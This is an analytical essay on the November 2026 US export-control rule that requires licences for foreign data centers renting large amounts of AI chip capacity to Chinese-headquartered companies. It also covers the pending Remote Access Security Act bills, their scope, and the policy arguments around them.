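Since November 19, 2026, the provider in Johor has needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it starts renting 1,000 H100s to the Shenzhen company, though a provider in Virginia still doesn't need one. The requirement comes from § 744.24, a new section of the EAR on chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comment period. In the preamble, BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls", because sellers already needed a licence to supply such companies with the chips themselves.

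### How the rule reaches a rental

Under section 744.24, whether the chips need a licence depends on what the data center will do with them. The requirement applies to the chips because they are items. The rule does not make renting an export, since computing time is still a service and a login to a rented server is still not an item.

The requirement can apply when the chips move. A California server maker that sells racks to an Indonesian telecoms company now needs a licence if it knows the racks will serve a large Shanghai customer. The requirement can also apply when the chips' use changes. Suppose the Johor provider bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Shenzhen company. The chips stay in their racks, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer, so whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs a licence. Morrison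 Foerster add that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

For large rentals, the rule settles whether taking on a new cloud customer can count as an in-country transfer when the chips themselves don't move, a question the EAR had left open since 2016. The control also depends on the chips rather than the provider's nationality, so it binds even a Malaysian provider with no American staff, which the restrictions on U.S. persons in § 744.6 would not cover.

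The rule "materially narrows" the position BIS took in its 2009 and 2014 opinions but does not "entirely upend" it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A provider that sells computing time is still not exporting anything to the customer, but it may need a licence for the chips it uses.

### What § 744.24 covers

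The control applies to advanced AI chips (entry 3A090), computers that contain them (4A090), and products of similar power that BIS lists elsewhere, for example because of their encryption functions. It also covers the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, which 3A090 lists in a separate paragraph. It does cover chips from a Taiwanese foundry, because BIS kept the worldwide reach of the provision that makes such chips subject to the EAR.

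Building the chips into something larger doesn't avoid the requirement. Suppose a German company builds a prefabricated data center worth $200 million, including $40 million of U.S.-origin AI chips. At 20 percent U.S. content, the data center would be under the usual 25 percent limit and could ordinarily fall outside the EAR. Section 744.24 has no such *de minimis* allowance, so anyone who knows that the data center will serve the Shenzhen company on this scale must still meet the requirement for the chips inside it.

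The rule applies only if the person who exports or transfers the chips has knowledge, as the EAR defines it, of the forbidden use at the time. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership. A chipmaker that checks a Malaysian provider and finds no sign of Chinese customers does not violate § 744.24 if the provider signs one a year later, but the provider then needs the licence. The chipmaker would have a much weaker defence if the provider had ordered the chips only after securing a Chinese customer, as Indosat did.

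BIS identifies the restricted customers by where they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered. This test once applied only to the buyer of the chips but now also applies to the renter, so ByteDance can no longer avoid it by renting through its Singapore subsidiary. The engineer's citizenship and location still don't affect whether a licence is required, so the Shenzhen company's rental in Johor needs one whether the engineer logs in from Shenzhen or San Jose.

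A restricted company is also unlikely to avoid the rule by using a middleman. The control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and covers power that a data center provides "to or for" a restricted company. If a Singapore contractor rents the chips and trains the model on the Shenzhen company's behalf, the work is being done for the Shenzhen company. The rule is harder to apply to a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore and has no parent in China. On the headquarters test alone, it would be free to rent, even with the same founders and engineers. Because providers have a duty to check for ownership or control, they should probably ask who owns the start-up, but having Chinese shareholders is not the same as having a Chinese parent company.

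BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the access only for this purpose, and the exception comes with reporting requirements. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a customer that did both on the same rented chips would not qualify. To use the exception safely, a provider would have to start checking what its customers run or rely on their word.

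BIS may still grant a licence. It will review applications case by case, which is more favourable to applicants than the presumption of denial it kept in January 2026 for chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The Shenzhen company might therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s in Johor than of buying them there.

### The threshold in chips and training runs

The requirement applies only if the access exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The law firm Pillsbury points to a technical note in entry 3A090 for the definition of TPP. The formula is:

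TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Training a language model consists mostly of such steps. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

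At 16 bits, an H100 performs about 495 trillion of these steps a second, which gives 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, for each chip. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, are therefore enough to exceed the threshold. The Shenzhen company's 125 servers total 15.8 million, about a third above the threshold.

Chips run at only part of their peak speed during training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights applied only to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take a cluster at the new threshold more than ten years.

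Training at 8 bits could roughly double the number of operations without changing the TPP, since an H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Even so, the threshold seems low enough to cover most clusters that could train a leading model from scratch in a few months. That may change, because developers keep finding better algorithms that let them train an equally capable model with less computing. If that continues, a cluster with 12 million TPP will be able to train a more capable model each year.

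It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. King estimates that a Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, which would give it a TPP of roughly 39,500. A rack of 72 such chips has a combined TPP of about 2.8 million and, at 40 percent of peak performance, performs about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 90 days. Four racks stay just below the threshold and a fifth exceeds it. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta come to more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan come to almost 50 times.

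TPP measures speed, not total work, so the length of a rental doesn't affect the sum. Renting 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while renting 700 for five years does not. At 40 percent of peak, the 700 chips would perform about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, roughly 14 times as many as the Shenzhen company's 1,000 chips in 90 days.

### Splitting a rental among sites

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Norway, or 7.9 million TPP per site. The rule adds the two sites together if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that operators network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites probably count together, putting the customer over the limit, if one provider runs both as a single cloud, but probably don't if two unrelated companies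 run them and the customer has an account with each.

Two separate halves would still be useful to the customer. Training one large model across distant sites is difficult because the chips exchange so much data, but a company can easily run different experiments at each site or answer users' questions from both. The definition leaves some doubt about a customer that connects two unrelated sites with its own software, because the sites would then share work through a digital link that neither operator set up.

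Splitting computing power among separate sites becomes impractical on a larger scale. King counted at least 670,000 H100-equivalents rented by Chinese companies, based on reports from journalists and companies. Keeping every site below the threshold would take nearly 900 unlinked data centers for that amount.

That calculation assumes that all the Chinese customers in a data center count together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary refers to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the restricted places, but its description of § 744.24(a)(1) refers to access for "an entity" headquartered there. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building in Johor. Under the first wording, the building provides 15.8 million TPP and needs a licence, but under the second, neither customer reaches the threshold. A cautious provider would add the two customers'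 capacity together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines for Chinese customers apart from the rest. The firm also names the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to consider commenting on.

### Chips that were already in place

The rule has a separate provision for data centers that were serving restricted customers above the threshold before publication. Under § 744.24(b)(3), they must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which means by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Public comments close on January 19, so BIS would have only four weeks to act on them before the deadline. (Some shipments that were already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.)

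The threat of future restrictions is an unusual way to enforce a licence requirement. BIS uses the word "must", and an operator that misses the deadline could be in violation of the EAR. But if the chips arrived and the customer logged in before November 19, the operator has neither moved the chips nor changed their use since then, so it is hard to identify the transfer that needs a licence. BIS can cut off an operator's future supplies without identifying such a transfer. On that reading, a provider that never planned to buy American chips again might risk carrying on. Nscale could hardly take that risk, because it has agreements with Chinese customers worth about $3 billion and has not yet supplied all the capacity.

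An old contract also does not exempt new chips from the licence requirement. If the Shenzhen company had rented 1,000 H100s since October and its provider ordered 500 more for the same job in December, a seller that knew about the job would need a licence to deliver them. Many Chinese companies have signed contracts for five to seven years, during which the data centers will need replacements and newer chips.

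### What stays outside the control

The largest gap is chips that never left the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and an in-country transfer happens only within a foreign country. The provider in Virginia does none of these things when it rents H100s to the Shenzhen company, whether it rents 1,000 or 100,000.

The rule could therefore push some Chinese customers towards American data centers, although Tan suspects that they have avoided them for fear of U.S. surveillance. American providers might also turn such customers away because of the obvious political risk. But the provider in Virginia does not have to ask BIS before serving them. There is disagreement over whether BIS could change that by itself or needs Congress to act.

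The rule is less clear for a provider with sites in both countries. Suppose it links 500 H100s in Virginia with 500 in Johor and offers all of them to the Shenzhen company. If the American chips count toward the total, the Johor site is part of a 15.8-million-TPP service, and sending chips to it requires a license. If only foreign sites count, the Johor site is below the threshold. BIS wrote that the control covers data centers "wherever located", which favors counting the American chips, but it also said the purpose was to control computing power in foreign data centers.

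Section 744.24 deliberately excludes customers below the threshold. A university can keep a $28,000 account, and a start-up can keep renting 700 H100s. That many chips may be enough to adapt a published model to a new purpose, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch. The older restrictions still apply to rentals of any size, so a U.S. provider needs a licence under § 744.6 if it knows a small customer is designing a missile for China.

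The rule doesn't control the finished model either. It covers only chips, computers and their associated software and technology, not the model weights that the Shenzhen company downloads. Section 744.24 doesn't stop the company from downloading a model it trained in Johor before the rule or in Virginia after it.

Paying to use someone else's model is harder to classify. Suppose an American developer runs its own model on chips in Malaysia, and the Shenzhen company sends it millions of questions a day. The Shenzhen company can't run its own programs on those chips, but the data center is computing for it. If answering its questions took more than 760 H100s, the phrase "indirect access" might cover the arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power for "training or running" advanced models, which partly supports this reading. But a customer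 that buys answers doesn't have access to computing power in the ordinary sense. BIS's old limit on high-performance computers distinguished people who could program the machine from people who only used what was on it, and a similar distinction here would leave the customer outside the rule.

### The five added countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customers are. A Malaysian-owned data center that serves only Malaysian banks must therefore wait for its supplier to get a licence. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that the chips might end up with people who aren't allowed to have them. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's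 national security adviser.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transactions. Stan says the supplier must report monthly. This exclusion doesn't extend to § 744.24. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Johor without a destination licence, but its supplier still needs an end-use licence if it knows the chips will give a Chinese customer access above the threshold. The table shows how the requirements combine for a new shipment of 1,000 H100s, all intended for the customers it names.

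| Buyer and customers | Delivery in Johor | Delivery in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Local company, serving local banks | Licence, because of the destination | No licence |
| Local company, serving the Shenzhen company | Licence, because of both the destination and the use | Licence, because of the use |
| U.S.-headquartered company, serving local banks | No licence, if the supplier reports | No licence |
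| U.S.-headquartered company, serving the Shenzhen company | Licence, because of the use | Licence, because of the use |
| Subsidiary of the Shenzhen company, for its own work | Licence, because of the destination and the buyer's headquarters | Licence, because of the buyer's headquarters |

The requirement for transfers within Malaysia makes it more important to resolve an old uncertainty about whether each cloud customer is a new end user of the chips. If so, a Malaysian provider could need a licence each time someone opened an account, even for one server. BIS is unlikely to have intended this, because a threshold of 760 H100s would then have little purpose in the countries where BIS sees the most risk. The threshold is therefore some evidence that BIS does not regard a small customer as a new end user.

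Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticised BIS for giving no country-by-country account of the evidence, and asked how much of the problem the bureau could solve by better enforcing existing rules. The outlet is small, but the criticism is fair. Smuggling was already illegal, and a licence application helps only if officials can check whether the applicant is telling the truth. But an exporter that must apply has to name the buyer before the chips leave, which gives officials something to investigate. The five-country list makes more sense as a response to smuggling than to rentals, since it leaves out Norway and Japan, where Chinese companies have rented thousands of chips.

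BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for the country in the export control system. BIS could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them.

The rule also addresses a third route: a Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise. BIS gave them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a place subject to the licence requirement.

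### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has now rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, as it promised in May 2025. This removes the worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips. Destination requirements again depend on whether a country is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which the United States singles out for national security, missile and arms embargo reasons, or is one of the five newly added countries. Norway is in none of these categories, so an H100 can go there without a licence as long as neither the buyer nor the use requires one.

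The repeal also removes entry 4E091, the control on model weights. The Shenzhen company's model was too small for the entry, but the removal affects larger models. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Chinese company's American subsidiary could have trained a very large model in Virginia but would have needed a licence to send the weights to China. After the repeal, § 744.24 restricts computing abroad, but neither the computing in Virginia nor the export of the weights needs a licence under the AI controls.

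BIS kept two parts of the old rule. The first extends the EAR to foreign-made chips worldwide. Without it, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Norway might never become subject to the EAR. The second is a licence exception for companies that need advanced chips during manufacturing.

### Who wrote the rule

The National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed the work on it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for AI under a recent executive order.) It is strange for an agency to announce this about its own regulation. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

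The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two people familiar with the process, had reported that the Commerce Department was finishing the rule and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The two accounts are compatible if other officials supplied the text and Commerce carried out the formal steps. BIS issued the rule under its own name and will decide on licences, so who drafted it probably does not affect its legal force. It may matter for interpretation, because the BIS staff whom providers would ask about the meaning of "indirect access" say they did not write the phrase.

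The government skipped the usual round of public comments before the rule takes effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act for the authority to skip them. The article wrongly describes the rule as aimed at data centers in countries under an arms embargo. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States, and the embargo list determines which customers the rule covers.

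### The dispute over past rentals

The rule also contains claims about whether earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If an earlier chip shipment violated the EAR, the seller could face penalties, and the regulations generally forbid anyone who knows about the violation from using or servicing the chips. A data center could therefore be barred from using its chips even if it had a licence for its future services.

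Where a non-Chinese company bought the chips lawfully and kept them, providers have a good argument that renting them out was legal before the new rule. BIS had advised since 2009 that computing time was not subject to the EAR, and in 2023 it was still considering whether to regulate rentals. Wiley likewise concludes in its alert that U.S. export controls did not previously bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence.

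Earlier rules could already apply to some data centers serving Chinese companies. A provider that bought chips under a licence naming Malaysian customers may have broken its terms by serving Chinese ones. A provider that knew its customer was working for Chinese military intelligence could have needed a licence, as BIS explained in May 2025. And a Chinese company's subsidiary that bought the chips itself was subject to the headquarters test. An ordinary commercial rental from an independent provider involved none of these circumstances. BIS also described the new control as an extension of existing ones, which makes it harder to argue that the existing ones already covered such rentals.

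### Reactions up to December 2026

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17 but did not specify any, according to EconoTimes. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights.

Singapore was more conciliatory. Two ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the impact, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They added that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. Under the new rule, however, a Singapore provider that obeys every law in Singapore and keeps its chips in its data center can still violate U.S. law by letting a Chinese customer use too many of them.

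In the United States, law firms told data center operators to review their supply contracts and their customers' ownership, and to consider objecting before the comment period ends. Moonshot's decision to drop its $150 million deal in Indonesia is the clearest sign so far that the rule changed what a customer did, but it doesn't show how BIS will treat a provider that applies for a licence. In early December, the deadline for existing services was still more than two months away.

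## Remote access as a controlled act: the proposed statute and the arguments

A provider in Virginia can still rent 1,000 H100s to the Shenzhen company without a licence, because the November 2026 rule affects data centers only by controlling chips that go abroad or change use there. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence for the Virginia rental. It would add using an item over a network to the acts that can be regulated, alongside exporting, reexporting and transferring the item. The House of Representatives has passed versions of the bill twice, but the Senate has not passed one.

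### What counts as remote access

In U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the text that the House passed in January 2026, the definition has five main parts:

- A foreign person has access to an item.
- The item is subject to U.S. jurisdiction under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The access comes from somewhere other than where the item is.
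- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands the second part to mean any item subject to the EAR. The definition can therefore cover H100s in Virginia and Johor, and also an internet-connected household appliance in Ohio. Only the requirement that the Secretary find a risk would exclude the appliance.

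The bill leaves open whether the Secretary makes that finding for a class of items, such as all chips in entry 3A090, or for each use. Under the first reading, one finding about AI chips could cover every foreign renter, including a Paris hospital using H100s across the city. Under the second, officials would have to judge the Shenzhen company's job separately from everyone else's. The first reading seems more practical because BIS could then write a general rule with exceptions.

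The bill could also apply to foreign persons inside the United States. A Chinese doctoral student who logs in to a university's H100s from a dormitory across campus is a foreign person using the chips from another place. The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to this student, and in 2006 BIS rejected a change that might have extended it to "mere operation" of equipment. The bill would let BIS require licences for such use over a network. It doesn't exempt students, though BIS could do so.

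The definition may also leave a loophole. A Delaware subsidiary of the Shenzhen company is not a foreign person. If the subsidiary rented the chips and only U.S. citizens and green card holders used them, BIS would have to argue that the parent was the real user. The House bill has no headquarters test to settle the question.

Finally, the access has to be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". Grammatically, these words describe the foreign user's access, although BIS would often be more interested in how careful the provider was. Someone who edits a holiday video on a website, with no reason to know that it runs on H100s, is probably outside the definition. The November rule requires knowledge, but if BIS applied the bill's negligence standard to providers, it could penalize one that merely failed to ask the questions a careful company would have asked. The difference would matter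 mainly for civil penalties, because the bill does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

### How the House bill amends the 2018 Act

The most important amendment is to section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act, which sets out what the President controls. It currently covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and certain activities of U.S. persons, such as help with missiles. The bill adds remote access by a foreign person as a separate category. BIS would no longer need to show that a rental was an export or a transfer, and its 2009 opinion that computing time is not an item would no longer affect the result.

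The bill makes matching changes in nine other sections:

| Section | Subject | Effect of the House bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1742 | Definitions | Defines remote access |
| 1752 | Policy | Adds remote access to the purposes of the controls |
| 1754 and 1755 | Commerce's powers and administration | Extends them to remote access, in places "including the provision thereof" |
| 1756 | Licensing | Allows licences for remote access |
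| 1757 | Compliance assistance | Extends help for companies to remote access |
| 1760 and 1761 | Penalties and enforcement | Lets BIS bar a violator from using items remotely or providing such use |
| 1767 | Relation to other laws | Adds remote access to a list of regulated acts |

In several places the bill replaces "export controls" with plain "controls", since the Act would now cover conduct that isn't exporting.

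Latham & Watkins explain that before anyone needed a new licence under the bill, BIS would have to issue regulations on which items are covered, who needs a licence and how officials review applications. BIS could limit those regulations to AI chips or apply them to many other products. The Secretary of Commerce would have to inform one committee in each chamber about planned rules and their likely economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval.

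### The narrower Senate bill

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on December 17, 2025. It has the same title as the House bill but would give BIS much less power.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
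| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Finding of risk | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No limit | The power ends after ten years |

Foreign persons of concern are those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Office of Sen. Dave McCormick (2025), a lead sponsor. They include companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. The Shenzhen company's Delaware subsidiary would therefore count under the Senate bill, but only when it used the chips from abroad.

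The Senate bill also gives examples of serious risk: training an AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to acquire, automates cyberattacks or deceives the people overseeing it; using tools built for offensive cyber operations; and conducting surveillance that undermines human rights. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but the phrase "has demonstrated" is more restrictive. If it means that someone must already have caused the danger with the item, BIS could not control a new kind of chip until that had happened. If a laboratory test is enough, the Senate and House bills differ much less.

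The four versions of the Shenzhen company's rental have different results under the two bills and the November rule. For the bills, "yes" means that BIS could require a licence once the Secretary has found a serious risk and BIS has written a rule.

| Data center | Engineer | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Shenzhen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia | San Jose | No | Yes | No |
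| Johor | Shenzhen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johor | San Jose | Yes | Yes | No |

The company could avoid the Senate bill by moving its engineer to California. It might have trouble getting visas for a large team, but a training job doesn't need many people to run it. Senators presumably added the location requirement to keep the bill from covering foreign students and employees in the United States, but the requirement also makes this workaround possible.

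### Two House votes and the defense bill

The House first passed the measure in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The text of that version covered only items on the Commerce Control List, wherever they were located. According to Latham & Watkins, it included remote access to quantum computers. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month.

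The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Every member who spoke in the debate supported it (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). They called remote access a loophole, but none gave a figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rented or what the controls would cost American providers.

One cosponsor, Representative Baumgartner of Washington, told the House that remote access meant access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is roughly the Senate's definition. The text before the House covered any foreign person, including a Canadian, so the speech understated the bill's scope.

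By March 2026 both bills were pending in the Senate Banking Committee. In June FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours strong measures against China, publicized a letter in which a coalition asked Congress to include the Act in the annual defense bill. The group said the Act would require U.S. cloud providers to check their customers' identities. Neither bill contains that requirement, although BIS might impose it by regulation.

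Also in June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. U.S. law generally prevents cloud companies from giving the government customers' content or records. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to U.S. adversaries. Moolenaar said in the same release that the bill would "require" companies to verify their users, but the release describes only voluntary reports. A provider in Virginia that suspected the Shenzhen company of designing weapons could report it, but the bill would not require a licence for the rental.

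The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive gave chip legislation new urgency. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes BIS's November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of them, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, with language that McCormick backed.

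That may be much less than the power in either version of the Remote Access Security Act. According to a July summary from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress, before approving licences for less advanced AI chips, that the exports would not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties. This is a condition on selling chips, so it would not affect renting out chips that stay in Virginia. The negotiators may have added something stronger since July, but if the new language covers only overseas data centers, as Faisal's description suggests, the Virginia rental will still not need a licence.

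A senior House Republican released the defense bill's text, more than 4,000 pages long, on December 8. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The bill takes language from the AI OVERWATCH Act and the two other chip bills, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that stays in the text has a good chance of becoming law.

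### Whether BIS already has the power

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS does not consider cloud services to be exports. In a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins, McCormick made the stronger claim that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI models by accessing advanced chips. BIS can reverse its position if it has only chosen to read "export" narrowly, but not if Congress never gave it power over the service.

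For data centers abroad, McCormick's claim turned out to be too broad. Eleven months after he introduced the bill, and without a new statute, BIS required licences for large rentals to Chinese companies by controlling the chips that a provider uses.

BIS has a weaker legal basis for controlling the rental of computers located in Virginia, because such a rental is neither an export nor an in-country transfer under the current definitions. To call it an export, BIS would have to abandon the position it has held since 2009 and define the term to cover much more than shipment and disclosure.

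BIS can require licenses for some services by U.S. persons, and the provider in Virginia is a U.S. person. But the 2018 Act limits this power to particular activities, such as work on missiles and help for foreign military intelligence. BIS might argue that any very large model trained for a Chinese company is likely enough to end up in a weapon. That argument would go well beyond its May 2025 statement and turn a power over specific activities into a general power over AI training.

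A condition on the sale of the chips, like BIS's old limit on who could use exported high-performance computers, wouldn't work either. A provider in Virginia that buys its chips from an American seller doesn't need an export licence, so BIS has no licence to attach the condition to.

BIS probably does need new authority from Congress, then, to control an ordinary commercial rental inside the United States. The government could still act under other authorities that don't depend on whether a rental is an export. Sanctions can restrict services directly, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers relied on executive orders outside the EAR.

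The repeated attempts to pass the Act are only weak evidence about the present law, because a legislator can support a bill to remove a doubt without believing that the agency has no power at all. In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo of Rhode Island said that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, a more cautious claim than McCormick's.

### What the Act would add to the November rule

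The largest addition to BIS's authority would be over data centers in the United States. If an engineer logged in from Shenzhen, either version of the Act would let BIS treat a data center in Virginia the same way as one in Johor, Malaysia.

People objected to making cloud rules depend on geography long before the chip controls. John Villasenor, an engineering professor, proposed dropping location from the rules in 2011, and Schoorl made a similar proposal in a law review in 2012. They were mainly concerned about controlled data, which a cloud provider may move between countries without the customer noticing. The argument is at least as strong for computing power, since the Shenzhen company gets the same trained model whether the servers are in Virginia or Johor. The House bill follows this argument only partly. The chip's location would no longer matter, but the user would still have to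 be somewhere other than where the chip is, so a foreign engineer at a terminal wired directly to the servers might not have remote access.

The Act would also make existing rentals easier to control. If the law controlled the use itself, each continued use could need a licence, and BIS would not have to identify a new transfer of chips already in place.

The House bill would also let BIS penalize a customer for using an item remotely without a licence. Under the November rule, the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, usually the seller or the provider. BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Shenzhen, but it could order American providers not to serve that company again.

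The House bill would extend the power beyond chips to software that customers run on a server without downloading it, a use that BIS decided in 2014 was not an export. A Chinese chip designer that is barred from downloading a controlled American design program could need a licence to run it through a browser. The Senate bill leaves this use out because it covers only infrastructure as a service. For the same reason, it probably would not cover a customer that only sends questions to an American AI model, though the House bill might.

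BIS could lower the November rule's threshold for foreign data centers, or bring back a control on exporting model weights, without the Act. Neither bill would cover chips outside U.S. jurisdiction, such as wholly Chinese chips in a Chinese data center.

### The case for controlling use

Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the supporters' argument in the House debate, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The argument is that the danger comes from what someone does with computing power, not from owning the chip. Since renting supplies the same power, the government should license rentals as it licenses sales. Wyden, one of the Senate sponsors, likewise said that foreign countries shouldn't be able to get around export bans by reaching servers over the internet. FDD Action (2026) endorses the bill for much the same reason.

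BIS explains the chip controls by pointing to what people could do with models trained on the chips, which supports the claim about danger. Every example in the Senate bill is also about use.

A cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can cut a customer off after the deal is done. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies could keep records, verify what large customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. They thought a provider could tell whether a job was large-scale training, and how much computing power it had used, largely from non-confidential information the provider already had.

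This is a good reason to prefer rentals to sales, but a weak reason to leave rentals unlicensed. Providers generally say they don't watch what customers run, and the law makes it risky for them to report what they do notice, which is the problem Gottheimer's bill is meant to address. Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits. The software can help show whether a chip is still in Johor, but not whether the person using it works for the Chinese army. A licence could require providers to monitor their customers, which they could otherwise choose not to do.

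### Whether customers would go elsewhere

A control on rentals works only to the extent that customers can't get the computing power elsewhere. They could use Chinese chips, smuggled chips, or several small rentals that each fall below the threshold. If they switched to Chinese chips, American companies would lose business, Chinese chipmakers would gain customers, and Washington could no longer cut off those customers' access to computing power.

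This objection was stronger before November 2026. If BIS had restricted only American data centers then, the Shenzhen company could have rented the same Nvidia chips in Johor. Large foreign rentals now need licences, so restricting American data centers as well would leave customers with fewer alternatives. The November rule also makes the American exception harder to defend, because BIS now restricts foreign providers' sales of a service that American providers may sell freely, which a Malaysian official could reasonably call protectionism.

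Moonshot's reported forecast of slower releases suggests that customers can't easily replace the chips, though a company asking for access has reasons to exaggerate its need. Chinese companies also rented abroad for years despite the cost and trouble, which they would have had little reason to do if domestic chips had been as good. That could change over time, because a ban that slows a Chinese developer in 2027 also gives it a reason to pay for better Chinese chips by 2030. Neither side in Congress estimated which effect is larger.

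Outsiders also can't check claims that American cloud companies' losses would be trivial or severe, because the largest companies won't disclose how much they rent to Chinese firms. At the old A100 price of about $10 an hour per server, the Shenzhen company's 125 servers would bring in $2.7 million over 90 days, and H100s would probably cost more. That is small for a large provider, but a deal the size of Tencent's in Japan would not be.

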